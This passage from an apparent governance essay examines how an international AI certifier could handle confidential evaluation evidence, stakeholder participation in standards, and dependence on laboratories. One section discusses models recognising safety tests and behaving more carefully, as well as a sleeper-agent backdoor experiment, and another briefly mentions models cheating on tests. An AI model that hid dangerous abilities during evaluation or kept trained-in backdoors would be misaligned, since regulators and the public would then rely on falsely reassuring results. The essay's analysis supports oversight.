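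Inspectors also may not record information they come across by chance that is unrelated to compliance. In a chemical plant, this protects the manufacturer's recipes. The rule would need an exception for AI, because an assessor who is testing a model's biology capabilities and notices that it can also break into a hospital network should record that.

When a member state alleges a breach of confidentiality, the OPCW's Director-General must investigate and can discipline staff or, in serious cases, lift their immunity from prosecution. But the OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff, so a company whose valuable formula leaked could not claim damages from it. An AI laboratory with billions of dollars invested in one model might want better terms before letting anyone copy the weights.

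The OPCW's Confidentiality Commission, whose 20 members serve in a personal capacity, hears disputes between a state and the organisation over breaches of confidentiality. According to the OPCW, it can also hear disputes that the conference of member states refers to it and disputes that two states agree to bring. Under the *Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (2013), hearings are private, and only people who need to know can see confidential evidence. The commission can ask the parties for summaries that leave out confidential information, which it may show to other member states. These procedures were revised in 2022.

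The OPCW's Confidentiality Commission did not receive a single dispute between its creation in 1997 and May 2016 (OPCW, 2016). In her *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, Odette Melono (2024), the organisation's deputy head, told members that they would practise conciliation and arbitration on a mock case, with help from the Permanent Court of Arbitration. The lack of cases up to 2016 might mean that the OPCW kept its secrets well, that nobody traced the leaks, or that governments preferred to complain in private.

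The bigger weakness is that, under the 2013 procedures, the commission hears only complaints about a failure to protect confidential information. Nobody can complain to it that the OPCW has kept too much secret, and companies and citizens cannot bring complaints at all. The World Bank's appeals board, by contrast, hears from people whom the Bank has refused information. An AI certifier would need procedures for both kinds of complaint. Otherwise, its staff would soon learn that they could get into trouble only for releasing too much.

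### Article 78 of the EU AI Act

*Article 78* of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities, approved private assessors and anyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. They must protect trade secrets, including source code, as well as public and national security, classified information and the conduct of inspections and audits. The protection for inspections and audits could cover test questions. The article does not list hazardous knowledge, but it would presumably count as a matter of public security. The rule has applied since 2 August 2025 under *Article 113*.

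Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing risk and exercising their powers. They must delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. Deletion makes theft less likely, but it could destroy the evidence needed for a later review. If assessors deleted the transcripts of the biological test after issuing the certificate, nobody could check whether they had marked the answers properly. A certifier could avoid this problem by including later review among the purposes for which it collects data.

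Article 78 does not affect authorities' rights and duties to issue warnings. It also lets the EU share confidential information with regulators in other countries that have agreed to protect it. If B were an EU member and C had such an agreement, B could tell C's regulator about the two answers that got past the safeguards. It is less clear whether B could tell an international certifier, because the provision mentions only other countries' regulators.

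Ian Gauci, a lawyer in Malta, argues in *Secrecy Without Oversight* (2025) that the Act protects companies too much, because a company can delay enforcement simply by claiming that something is a trade secret, while the regulator has to prove that it needs to see it. He makes a useful distinction between publishing information and showing it to a regulator in confidence. He also cites a February 2025 judgment in which the EU Court of Justice held that a credit-scoring company could not simply invoke trade secrets to avoid explaining an automated decision, and that a court or supervisory authority has to weigh the company's claim.

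His reading of Article 78 is too harsh. He quotes a clause about not hindering effective enforcement that the article does not contain, and the article mostly governs what officials do with information they already have. Article 92 covers access to models. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's annotated text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission may request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and may appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The request must set a deadline and state the fines for refusing.

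Gauci has a better point about procedure, since Article 78 sets no deadline for deciding whether something is a trade secret. He proposes giving a company 30 days to justify its claim. If the company did not justify it adequately, the regulator would automatically get to see the material in a secure setting. A certifier is in a stronger position than a regulator investigating a model already on sale. The laboratory cannot sell in B until it has a certificate, so it would lose money by arguing for months about what the assessors may see.

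### Ways of showing part of the evidence

Under tiered access, different groups receive different versions of the same record. The OPCW has run such a system, with three levels of classification, since the 1990s, so the administrative methods are well established. The difficulty with AI is deciding how to classify each document, because one transcript may contain a harmless question, a dangerous answer and a clue to the laboratory's methods. An official who is unsure will usually choose the highest level. The OPCW's annex says the classification system should ensure that information stays confidential only for a justified period. An AI body could apply this by requiring officials to give a reason for each document's classification and a date when it expires.

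Outside reviewers with security clearance can read material withheld from the public and then say publicly whether they agree with the decision, without giving reasons that would be hazardous to publish. If one reviewer in five objected, B's ministry would know to ask questions. EU law already provides for independent experts, but each country grants its own security clearances, and A might not trust someone B had cleared. The OPCW's practice of notifying a state before clearing an employee offers a compromise. An international AI certifier could use this method, but it would need a treaty on whose clearance counts.

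Published summaries are the easiest method to adopt, and AI security institutes already produce them, but the people under scrutiny choose what to include. The body could reduce this problem by fixing the contents in advance and asking the reviewers to confirm that each summary is fair. Every summary should state the number of tasks, because a percentage alone can sound much more reassuring than the full result. In the biological test, the model gave usable help on two of 40 tasks, so a summary could say that the safeguards blocked 95% of dangerous requests. If the tasks were a random sample of what a terrorist might ask, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of usable help would run from about 0.6% to 17%.

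Delayed release needs no new technology. It suits retired test questions and old training methods, but not hazardous answers. It does little to protect people at immediate risk, because a report that appears three years later will describe a model that few people still use. Its main value is that assessors know somebody will eventually read their work. It works only if the body keeps the records, so a strict duty to delete data would make it impossible.

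Technical verification could let the body prove something about a model without revealing the model. In one design, the laboratory combines the weights W with a random number r, applies a hash function, which turns any file into a short string, and publishes the result, c = h(W, r). It is computationally infeasible to recover the weights from c or to find another model that gives the same string. The laboratory then loads the weights, and the assessors load the test, into a processor that keeps both encrypted in its memory, a method called confidential computing. The processor runs the test and signs a statement that the model with string c produced certain answers.

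In principle, this would solve two of the secrecy problems, because the assessors would never see the weights and the laboratory would never see the questions. B could later demand evidence that the model on sale had the same string. But specialists would still have to mark the answers, and everyone would have to trust the maker of the processor. Cryptographic proofs could reduce the need for that trust, but they would require much more computation and could not show that the 40 tasks were the right ones to set.

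These methods are much less mature. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI Models* presents confidential verification as a way to ease tension between states and ranks checks on computing power among the most promising methods. The board advises the Secretary-General and is separate from the Scientific Panel on AI. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* summarises the board's paper, which also covers confidential computing, jointly operated data centres and cryptographic protocols. The board cautions that verification tools built into chips are not yet widely available, and that nobody can reliably tell what a model can do by examining its internal workings.

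*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) lists outside access to models, the protection of evaluation data and verifiable audits among the field's unsolved problems, and describes many of the tools it discusses as hypothetical. A body that opened in 2027 could use signed records and secure rooms, but it should not promise governments that cryptography will remove the need to trust anyone.

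### What each party would learn from the biological test

Suppose the body has certified the model on condition that the laboratory first repairs the fault behind the two dangerous answers, and that A's intelligence service suggested one of the tasks. The table shows a reasonable way for the body to divide up its record.

| Information | Laboratory | Government of A | Government of B | Public, including C |
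|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision, limit, model version and total scores | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, after the repair |
| Which stages the model helped with | Yes | Cleared officials | Cleared officials | No |
| The two answers that got past the safeguards | Yes | Cleared officials | Cleared officials | No |
| The other 38 questions | No | No | No | Harmless ones, once retired |
| Marking guide | No | No | No | No |
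| Weights and training methods | Already has them | Only under A's own law | No | No |
| Intelligence behind one task | No | Yes | Only if A agrees | No |
| Whether the outside reviewers agreed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The laboratory has to see the two dangerous answers to repair the fault, but it could then train the model to refuse only those two questions. The assessors should therefore retire both questions and test the repair with new ones. Thorough evaluation takes a lot of work because the assessors have to replace part of the test every time they explain a fault to the laboratory.

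Neither government sees the unused questions, because A's officials might pass them to the laboratory and B's might pass them to a competitor in B. This is uncomfortable for B, whose delegate has to vote on a certificate without reading the test. B could nominate one of the cleared reviewers, who would read everything except perhaps the task based on A's intelligence. If A withheld that task from the reviewers, the body could leave it out of the score, so that no certificate depended on evidence only one government had seen.

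The public would learn the limit, the two totals, and that outside reviewers agreed. From this the hospital association could argue that 5% was too high or that 40 tasks were too few. It would have to rely on the reviewers to tell whether the assessors had marked a dangerous answer as harmless. The best safeguard C could hope for would be a reviewer chosen by non-member states. Even if C's government had no right to see the test, it would also need a prompt warning if somebody found a way around the repaired safeguards.

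In C, the laboratory receives more information than anyone else, and it could use that information to contest a refusal. The appeals procedure has to settle how much of the remaining evidence against it the laboratory should see.

### When a model recognises the test

All these arrangements depend on the model behaving in the test as it would in use. If it recognises the test and behaves more carefully, the body can publish an honest and complete record that still misleads its readers. Tony Rost of the Superintelligence Governance Institute argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) that disclosure then stops working as a remedy. The paper compares six arrangements and distinguishes six causes of what Rost calls governance opacity.

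Disclosure can solve some accountability problems. American courts have used a sentencing program called COMPAS, whose maker treats its method as a trade secret. An ordinary statistician could understand the method, so a court could solve the problem by ordering the company to reveal it. Disclosure helps less when a regulator has too much to read, or when technical committees turn words such as "fairness" into specifications. Rost thinks it fails when the thing being evaluated has no equivalent of the physical quantities that nuclear inspectors measure. It also fails when the system changes its behavior in response to the test, and when companies set, run and interpret their own tests.

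He assessed each arrangement against the same six criteria. Legitimacy means that the people bound by the arrangement could accept its reasons, and accountability follows Bovens's definition. Corrigibility means that outsiders can correct or stop the system. Non-domination means that affected people can contest decisions, and subsidiarity means that the lowest effective level of government makes them. Resilience means that the arrangement survives stress.

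| Question | Sentencing algorithms in American courts | American regulation of medical AI | EU AI Act | IAEA safeguards | Britain's AI Security Institute | Laboratories' voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Failing |
| Accountability | Strained | Strong | Strained | Strong | Adequate | Failing |
| Corrigibility | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained | Failing | Strained |
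| Non-domination | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Subsidiarity | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained |
| Resilience | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Strained | Failing |

Rost rates the IAEA's accountability as strong, and higher than that of the British institute, even though most of the IAEA's evidence is secret and the institute publishes software and results. The IAEA reports to a board that can question it and refer a country to the Security Council. The rating fits the view that answering to a forum with power matters more than publishing evidence. But Rost also credits the agency's physical measurements. Inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of uranium, and another team could repeat the work. An AI evaluation can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one, so a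 secret negative finding from AI assessors deserves less trust than one from nuclear inspectors.

Rost made the ratings alone, using a framework he designed, and he admits that another analyst might reach different conclusions in borderline cases. When he orders the arrangements by how far the AI outstrips its overseers, the numbers of strained or failing ratings are three, one, three, four and six. This ordering leaves out the IAEA, which he treats only as a comparison. The trend depends heavily on the voluntary commitments, which might have done badly because they are voluntary rather than because of what the models can do. Rost says he cannot separate the two explanations with his sample, and he offers the pattern as a hypothesis for other raters to check.

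His claim about test recognition needs separate evidence, which he takes from other researchers. He cites work in which frontier models identified safety evaluations with nearly 80% accuracy, and says the models adjusted their answers accordingly. However, the accuracy figure measures only recognition, not whether the models changed their behaviour because of it. He also cites an experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models to write safe computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Because the researchers trained it in deliberately, the experiment shows that such behaviour can survive safety training, but not how often it arises on its own.

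A model that recognises tests could appear much safer than it is. Let q be the share of test tasks that the model recognises as tests, and p the rate at which it gives dangerous help when it suspects nothing. In the worst case, the model refuses whenever it recognises a test, and the assessors observe a rate of (1 − q)p. They observed 5% in the biological test, which implies a rate in ordinary use of 5% if q is zero and 25% if q is 80%. The 80% accuracy that Rost cites probably also counts ordinary conversations that a model identified correctly, so it is not a direct estimate of q.

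This problem affects the secret record as much as the public one. A cleared reviewer with every transcript would see the same two failures in 40, and Rost argues that even full access to the weights and training logs might not settle how the model would behave in use. The argument is therefore no reason for the body to publish less, but it does strengthen the case for hiding questions and formats, since a model trained on published tests may be better at spotting new ones. Public testing tools such as Britain's Inspect carry some of this risk, although other teams need them to check results.

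B's ministry would learn more from the 5% figure if the assessors also reported how often the model's written reasoning mentioned a test, and whether the model refused more often in obvious tests than in realistic ones. Neither piece of information is hazardous or a trade secret. But a model can recognise a test without writing about it, so a low count would not prove that q was low. Reports of real misuse after release avoid this problem because no test is involved, but they arrive after somebody has had a chance to cause harm, and most would have to come from the laboratory.

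Rost points out that a regulator can order a system shut down without understanding how it works. The body could use that power by issuing short-term certificates and suspending them if reports of misuse contradicted the test results. If the assessors suspected that the model had recognised most of the 40 tasks, B would be wise to treat 5% as the lowest plausible rate and ask for a new test before admitting the model.

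## Who takes part in writing the standards

Before assessors test any model, the people who write the standard decide which attacks to simulate and how often a model may give dangerous help, including whether 5% is acceptable. They may have made these choices years before a hospital association in C can object to a certificate.

### Five levels of participation

Suppose the body drafts a rule that a model may succeed in at most one in 20 simulated break-ins to hospital networks. The simulated hospitals run up-to-date software, as most hospitals in A and B do. Many hospitals in C use software that its makers no longer update, so a model that passes the test might still break into them easily. The association could have any of five levels of influence over the draft.

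| Level | What the association can do | What the body can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Read the draft and find out when members will vote | Adopt it without hearing from anyone |
| Comment | Send evidence about the software in C's hospitals | Ignore the evidence |
| Reasoned reply | Read why the body rejected its evidence, and criticise a bad reason | Keep the draft, with some embarrassment |
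| Drafting | Help to design the simulated networks | Change the design before the vote |
| Voting | Vote against the rule | Outvote the association |

The order is approximate. An engineer who designs the simulated networks but has no vote may have more influence than a delegate who first sees the finished text a week before voting.

A vote also has a drawback. Stewart (2014) points out in *Addressing Problems of Disregard in Global Regulatory Governance* that people who share in a decision cannot, to that extent, hold the decision-makers to account. If the association voted for the standard and a certified model then helped someone attack a hospital, its complaint would be partly about its own decision. The association might do better with a right to a reasoned reply and an appeal than with one vote among 50.

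### Disregard

Stewart uses "disregard" for international regulators' neglect of people to whom they are not accountable. A regulator can disregard a group in its procedures by failing to find out how a decision would affect the group, refusing the group's evidence, or leaving the group's interests out of its stated reasons. It can also disregard a group in the decision itself by giving the group's interests too little weight and harming the group without justification.

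An international regulator can neglect people without intending to. It typically has one mission, and its staff lose sight of people who are neither clients nor useful to that mission. The governments and industries behind the regulator often overlook the same people. Stewart also draws on the scholars Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs, who argue that moving decisions to the international level strengthens ministers at the expense of parliaments and courts, where weakly organised groups have some protection. They add that having so many specialised bodies prevents developing countries from combining their influence across subjects.

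Stewart describes how regulators from the EU, the United States and Japan joined the pharmaceutical industry in the International Conference on Harmonisation to agree on how companies should test drugs. The Conference broadly authorised placebos in clinical trials. Companies were running trials in developing countries because trials cost less there, and Stewart says the Conference marginalised the ethical objections of doctors and some of those countries. If regulators and laboratories from A and B wrote the AI standard together, C's patients would be in much the same position as the people who received the placebos.

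Stewart thinks that only some of the people harmed by a decision have a right to be considered. The World Trade Organization may ignore a firm ruined by foreign competition, because the WTO's mission is to open markets. He considers the moral claim overwhelming when a decision seriously harms a distinct group, and possibly weaker when many people each suffer a small harm. Patients in C fall between these cases, since each faces a small chance of grave harm. That would be a poor excuse for the body to say it owes them little, because it could identify the hospitals with old software even if it could not predict which patients would suffer.

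### The Basel consultations

The Basel Committee negotiated its 1988 capital rules in closed meetings but revised them much more openly. Barr and Miller (2006), in *Global Administrative Law: The View from Basel*, compare the revision to the procedure American agencies use, where an agency publishes a draft rule and invites comments before deciding. The committee's first paper, in 1999, drew more than 200 letters. The second, in 2001, ran to 541 pages with its supporting documents and drew 259 comments, and the third, in 2003, drew 187. The committee put comments online, held workshops, and asked banks to work out how the proposals would affect their capital. More than 350 banks in over 40 countries did so.

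Barr and Miller think the Basel Committee listened. It reduced the capital charge for lending to small businesses and dropped a proposed minimum charge for operational risk, which covers losses from events such as fraud and computer failures. It also took advice from supervisors in non-member countries. Sixteen agencies from those countries had already helped draft its 1997 principles of banking supervision. Barr and Miller conclude that the process was far from ideal but could be a model for other international rule-makers.

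They admit it is hard to know what caused the changes. European banks had complained about the charge for small-business lending, but so had the German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, with support from the Japanese and Italian governments. The committee might have made that concession regardless of the letters it received.

Most of the 259 comment letters in 2001 came from large industry players, and only one came from a community group. Stewart observes that campaigners spent enormous resources opposing genetically modified crops and none on international financial regulation, although consumers had a great deal at stake. Campaigners were therefore absent partly by choice, which is understandable given the 541 pages to read.

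Industry groups still respond to consultations. In March 2026, three financial trade associations jointly answered a Basel consultation on publishing banks' risk disclosures in machine-readable form (IIF/ISDA/GFMA, 2026). One of them, the IIF, has around 400 members in more than 60 countries. Few national consumer groups would be motivated enough to compete with that on such a subject.

Later writers judged the results less favourably. Lall (2009) argues that the revised rules were an underlying cause of the financial crisis, and attributes their failure to capture, in which a regulator's decisions come to favour the interests of those it regulates. Young (2012) complains in *Transnational regulatory capture?* that scholars often use that word without understanding precisely how capture works.

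Leaked records of the Basel Committee's votes suggest that banks can influence its standards through their national regulators, without writing to the committee themselves. According to *The political economy of financial regulation*, a regulator was 30% more likely to oppose a proposal if its country's leading bank opposed it. The bank and the regulator may sometimes have had the same good reason, such as a rule that suited their banking system badly.

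Commain (2022) sets a stricter test of influence. The final rule must differ from the proposal, the change must be one the lobbyists wanted, and the lobbying must have caused it. Across 29 issues in the rules that followed the crisis, industry won concessions, but regulators also adopted demanding measures that industry strongly opposed. The banks seem to have weakened the rules in places without controlling them.

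### The EU's code for general-purpose AI

The EU involved many people in writing its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting in September 2024. Thirteen independent experts chaired four working groups and wrote the text. They released three drafts for comment before the European Commission published the final version in July 2025.

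Participants had unequal roles from the start. Article 56 of the Act lets the EU's AI Office invite model providers to help draw up a code, whereas civil society groups, academics and others may "support the process". Providers also had separate workshops with the chairs. In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, called this privileged access and complained that civil society could only submit written comments and vote online for the questions it wanted answered. Participants also had only two weeks to comment on the first draft.

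There were two practical reasons for separate meetings. A laboratory knows better than anyone whether it can run a particular test before every release. Signing the Code was also voluntary, so a text that every laboratory rejected would have achieved little. But the second reason concerns bargaining power, and it gives a laboratory an incentive to hint that it might not sign. Meta still refused to sign the final version.

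The second draft would have required developers of the most capable models to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft moved that risk to an optional list, to the dismay of civil society groups. The workshops may have caused this change, but that is as hard to establish as the reason for Basel's concession on small businesses. An AI certifier may have to meet laboratories privately to discuss trade secrets, but if it does, it should at least publish which changes the laboratories asked for.

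### International technical committees

Members of international technical committees can both draft standards and vote on them. The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI has 45 participating countries, each with one vote, and 25 observers. There is very little public information about who drafts a standard, so Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 experts, including people who write AI standards, use them or work in rival institutions. The results are informed opinions, mainly about standards for fairness in language models, and they cannot show how common a problem is.

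One interviewee called AI the most diverse standards process they had worked on. But the interviewees also said that civil society, small and medium-sized companies, and the Global South were underrepresented because taking part requires so much time and money. One person estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the procedures. Another said that big technology companies pay experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five.

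Giving each country one vote does not remove this advantage. Some interviewees said that large companies place experts on several national committees, so one employer can influence several countries' votes. Countries in the Global South participated less in discussions and often abstained.

Abstentions can lower the number of votes needed to block or pass a draft standard, because ISO leaves them out of the count and rejects a draft if more than a quarter of the votes cast are negative. If all 45 participating countries voted, and nobody else did, 12 could block a draft and 34 could pass it. If 15 of them abstained, eight could block it and 23 could pass it.

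The interviewees also said that OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent from these committees. Such companies prefer faster institutions, which produce documents that often work like standards. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes plans by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. Austin objects that companies and officials are settling such matters in private meetings, without the public. If B's ministry adopted the companies' document because it was ready first, the diversity of ISO's committee would make no difference.

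### Countries without a seat

A UN advisory body found in 2024 that Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States belonged to all seven main AI initiatives, while 118 states belonged to none.

Attendance at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was much broader. ICAAD, a human rights organisation, reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 member states and over 1,500 written submissions. Some of the speakers came from civil society. Zach Lampell of the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law called for a guaranteed right to contest harmful decisions that officials or companies make with the help of AI. Jamila Venturini of Derechos Digitales, a digital rights organisation, also spoke in the official sessions.

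Almost nine in ten UN members therefore attended, whereas fewer than four in ten had belonged to any of the initiatives counted in 2024. But the Dialogue produced no negotiated text to draft or vote on, so in the terms of the table above, countries that attended could only comment. States with frontier laboratories have little reason to keep others out of a meeting that decides nothing, so high attendance is weak evidence that these states would share control of a certifier.

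*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* describes a trade-off between legitimacy and both speed and expertise. It rates a club of ten countries and the EU, the first signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI, as fast and expert but low in legitimacy. It rates a globally inclusive committee as slow and less expert but high in legitimacy, and places a group built around the United States and China between the two on speed and legitimacy. It recommends the club for standards such as safety thresholds for frontier models, and the inclusive committee for shared methods of interpreting how models work.

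From C's point of view, this is backwards, because a threshold determines how much risk C's hospitals must bear, while a shared research method hardly affects them. The club might still have to write the first threshold if the danger were urgent, but other countries could then have a right to reopen it within a year.

Countries outside the club can also build expertise. On 27 October 2026 an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence opened in Eswatini, according to The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper. AICE Africa, which works on AI governance, and Eswatini's standards authority run it. They want Africa to depend less on foreign experts to judge whether AI systems are safe and suitable for its people. They intend to train regulators, auditors and standards officers, bring African experience into international standards, and build a laboratory to test AI under local conditions.

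A laboratory like that could help C show that a model which fails against modern hospital software succeeds against older versions. Drafters would find that evidence harder to dismiss than a general complaint about exclusion. But the Eswatini laboratory is still only a proposal, and testing an unreleased model would require the developer's cooperation.

Even giving C's government a seat might not help patients in C, since, as Stewart notes, some authoritarian governments have little regard for most of their citizens. *From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure* (Venturini and Meira, 2026) proposes a permanent international mechanism for documenting harm from AI. Affected communities, journalists and trade unions could send it evidence before researchers had reached a consensus. It would mostly record harm that had already happened, which is a serious limitation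 where the first incident could be a disaster. It would be more useful for hospital attacks, because the drafters could use records of past break-ins to decide which old software to simulate.

### Whether open consultation favours the laboratories

Laboratories would probably answer an AI certifier's consultations more often and at greater length than anyone else, as the banks did in Basel. Stewart expects national authorities to accept an international rule more readily if outsiders had a chance to comment on it. A consultation that only laboratories answered could therefore even make matters worse, by making the standard look more legitimate to B's ministry without involving anybody new.

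Stewart accepts that unequal resources may tilt decisions towards business, but argues that weaker groups are generally better off with formal procedures than with informal dealings that powerful interests dominate. He relies largely on domestic public interest law, where courts can enforce the procedures, so his argument is weaker for an international body. But the leaked Basel votes support him. If the AI body accepted no comments, the laboratory in A could still talk to A's ministry, but the hospital association would lose its only way of reaching the drafters.

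But the body should not treat comments as a vote. If 180 of 200 letters oppose the limit on break-ins, the count mainly reflects which groups employ people to write letters. One letter about the software in C's hospitals could be more useful than 50 copies of a trade association's text.

### Money, seats and replies

Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees wanted small, continuing grants for academics and for participants from the Global South. Some of them said that wider participation had slowed the committees, because people who could not attend regularly missed meetings and newcomers then reopened questions that were almost settled. Steady funding would reduce the absences and the delay. A grant that let a civil society expert work 40 hours a week instead of five would cut a company specialist's time advantage from 16:1 to 2:1, although the company might have several specialists.

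The EU already pays organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses to take part in European standard-setting, though they cannot vote. An AI certifier could fund similar groups from a fixed share of its application fees, as long as the laboratories paying the fees had no say in who received the money.

Balanced seats would give such groups real power. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, divides its members into environmental, social and economic chambers. Each chamber has a third of the votes however many members it has, so companies cannot gain votes simply by signing up more members. Each chamber also divides its votes equally between the global North and the global South.

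Stewart doubts that most existing bodies would accept anything like this. Powerful members do not want to share authority, a larger membership may make the body less effective, and it is often unclear who can speak for a scattered group. The Council avoided the first problem because campaigners helped to found it. An AI certifier would therefore need to settle the division of seats in its founding treaty, before any state had a veto to defend. The people holding those seats would also need paid staff, or they might abstain as often as the smaller delegations do at ISO.

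A duty to answer comments would be cheaper and easier for governments to agree to. The body would publish a reply to every distinct argument before the members voted. Fifty identical letters would get one reply, so laboratories would gain nothing by flooding the consultation. If the body also had to say which evidence had led it to change the draft, outsiders would find it easier than Barr and Miller did to work out why the text had changed.

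Replying to comments takes time, and a body can reply evasively. In Stewart's view, notice, comment and reasons do not make a body accountable unless an independent court or tribunal can review its decision. Even an evasive reply, though, would give the hospital association something to show B's ministry, which could refuse to adopt the standard until the body had tested models against the software that C's hospitals use.

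## Dependence on the laboratories being judged

The body needs the laboratory to hand over a model before it can test it against the old software in C's hospitals. The assessors may also need the laboratory's engineers to explain how to get the model's best performance, and many of the assessors will have worked at a laboratory or hope to. If the laboratory also pays for the test, the body still reaches its own verdict but depends on the laboratory for almost everything else.

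A certifying body can be captured without bribery. Suppose the limit for dangerous answers is 5%, and a model has given two in 40 biological tasks. A specialist could reasonably call a third answer either usable help or too vague to matter. If the assessors count it as dangerous, the rate is 7.5% and the laboratory loses a market. If they don't, the rate is 5% and the model passes. Assessors who know that the laboratory will choose next year's assessors may sincerely find the answer too vague.

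### Five channels of dependence

A laboratory can influence its assessors through access to the model, test methods, expert staff, money and the threat to stop cooperating.

A laboratory could give assessors access to a model and still leave them very little chance of finding a problem, because it may decide which version they see, whether they can switch the safeguards off, and how long they have. Suppose the model gives usable help on a certain task in 2% of attempts. Assessors with time for one attempt have a 2% chance of seeing the problem. A criminal with a subscription can make 100 independent attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

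The laboratory's home government can also cut off access. In 2026 the United States blocked laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, and it lifted the block only in October. The institute is probably among the best-qualified assessors in the world, but its expertise was of little use for judging unreleased models it could not obtain. An international body would have the same problem if the laboratory's home government could forbid the laboratory to share its models.

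Assessors' dependence on the laboratory for test methods is harder to notice. The laboratory's engineers know which prompts and software tools bring out the model's abilities, and assessors who lack that knowledge may underestimate the model. But if the laboratory also suggests the tasks, it can steer the assessors towards dangers it has already dealt with. This can happen without dishonesty, because people naturally suggest the tests they know.

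Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and laboratories pay them more than governments do. An assessor who hopes to join a laboratory next year has a reason not to annoy it. But excluding everyone with industry experience makes posts harder to fill. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation had trouble keeping a director in 2026. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Trump administration replaced its first choice, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic, and that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months.

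A laboratory's payments give it the most influence over an assessor when it can hire another one instead. The threat to withdraw cooperation strengthens every other channel of influence, and the laboratory rarely has to state it. Meta showed that the threat can be real when it refused to sign the EU's code for general-purpose AI. Ten AI companies agreed in November 2026 to permit some independent testing under the Paris Call, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, but Google and Meta had not signed.

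### The case for involving the laboratories

Assessors have strong reasons to rely on what a laboratory knows. It has watched its model throughout training and may have seen it cheat on tests or behave differently when it seemed to suspect it was being tested. Assessors who saw only the finished model would have to rediscover all this in a few weeks. They also need colleagues who understand how laboratories work well enough to notice what one has left out, since a body staffed entirely by outsiders might be independent but easy to fool.

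A certificate is useless if it is issued after the model is obsolete. A treaty organisation could take years to agree on a budget and recruit staff, whereas the laboratories already have tests, computers and specialists. If the choice is between an imperfect industry body next spring and an excellent international one in 2032, the industry body could prevent more harm in the meantime.

Security is another reason to test on the laboratory's own computers, since a small assessor probably cannot protect a copy of the weights as well as the laboratory can.

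Laboratories may even want strict assessors, at least for their competitors. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI called for common industry standards, so that companies that take longer over testing do not lose out to faster ones. This motive is believable because it is self-interested, but each laboratory would still prefer a lenient assessor when its own results are borderline.

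Public money does not guarantee independence either, since a body that depended on contributions from two governments would hesitate to embarrass them. So the body should use the laboratories' knowledge, computers and money, but should not let the laboratories choose the assessors, set the pass mark or decide how much time the assessors get.

### Hassabis's standards body

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led body to test frontier models before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers, and hoped it would be operating before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

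The frontier laboratories would fund the body. Most of its board would be independent technical experts, and TechCentral, a South African news site, reports that industry, government and open-source developers would also have seats. The body would design tests for deceptive behaviour and for dangerous abilities in biology and hacking. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* explains that the body would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on national security. Start-ups and academic groups whose models fell below the frontier would be exempt.

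Developers would submit models voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. Hassabis did not say who would decide that the tests were good enough, and the laboratories might never agree that they were. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Kahn's readers that he understood the pragmatic case for starting voluntarily but wanted independent audits and a precise plan for making the scheme compulsory.

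The notice period is also unclear. Kahn describes it as at least 30 days before release, but TechCentral quotes Hassabis as writing "up to 30 days before release". Under that wording, a laboratory could comply by handing over its model two days before release, which would hardly be enough time to set up a biological test, let alone repeat each task 100 times.

Other laboratory leaders welcomed the proposal. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before the public could use them. Amodei preferred a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground aircraft. The leaders' agreement suggests that their companies would take part, but it is less reassuring about whose interests the body would serve.

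Foreign countries would have no say in the body, though Kahn thinks it could become the world's standard-setter in practice, much as many countries rely on the American drug regulator. TechCentral points out that the framework gives African governments no voice in a body that would decide which models reach African markets. B and C would be in the same position.

### How the United States supervises FINRA

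FINRA writes rules for brokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. American law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to join, so a broker who dislikes an inspection cannot simply leave and keep trading. Member firms fund FINRA, but governors from outside the industry outnumber those from inside it.

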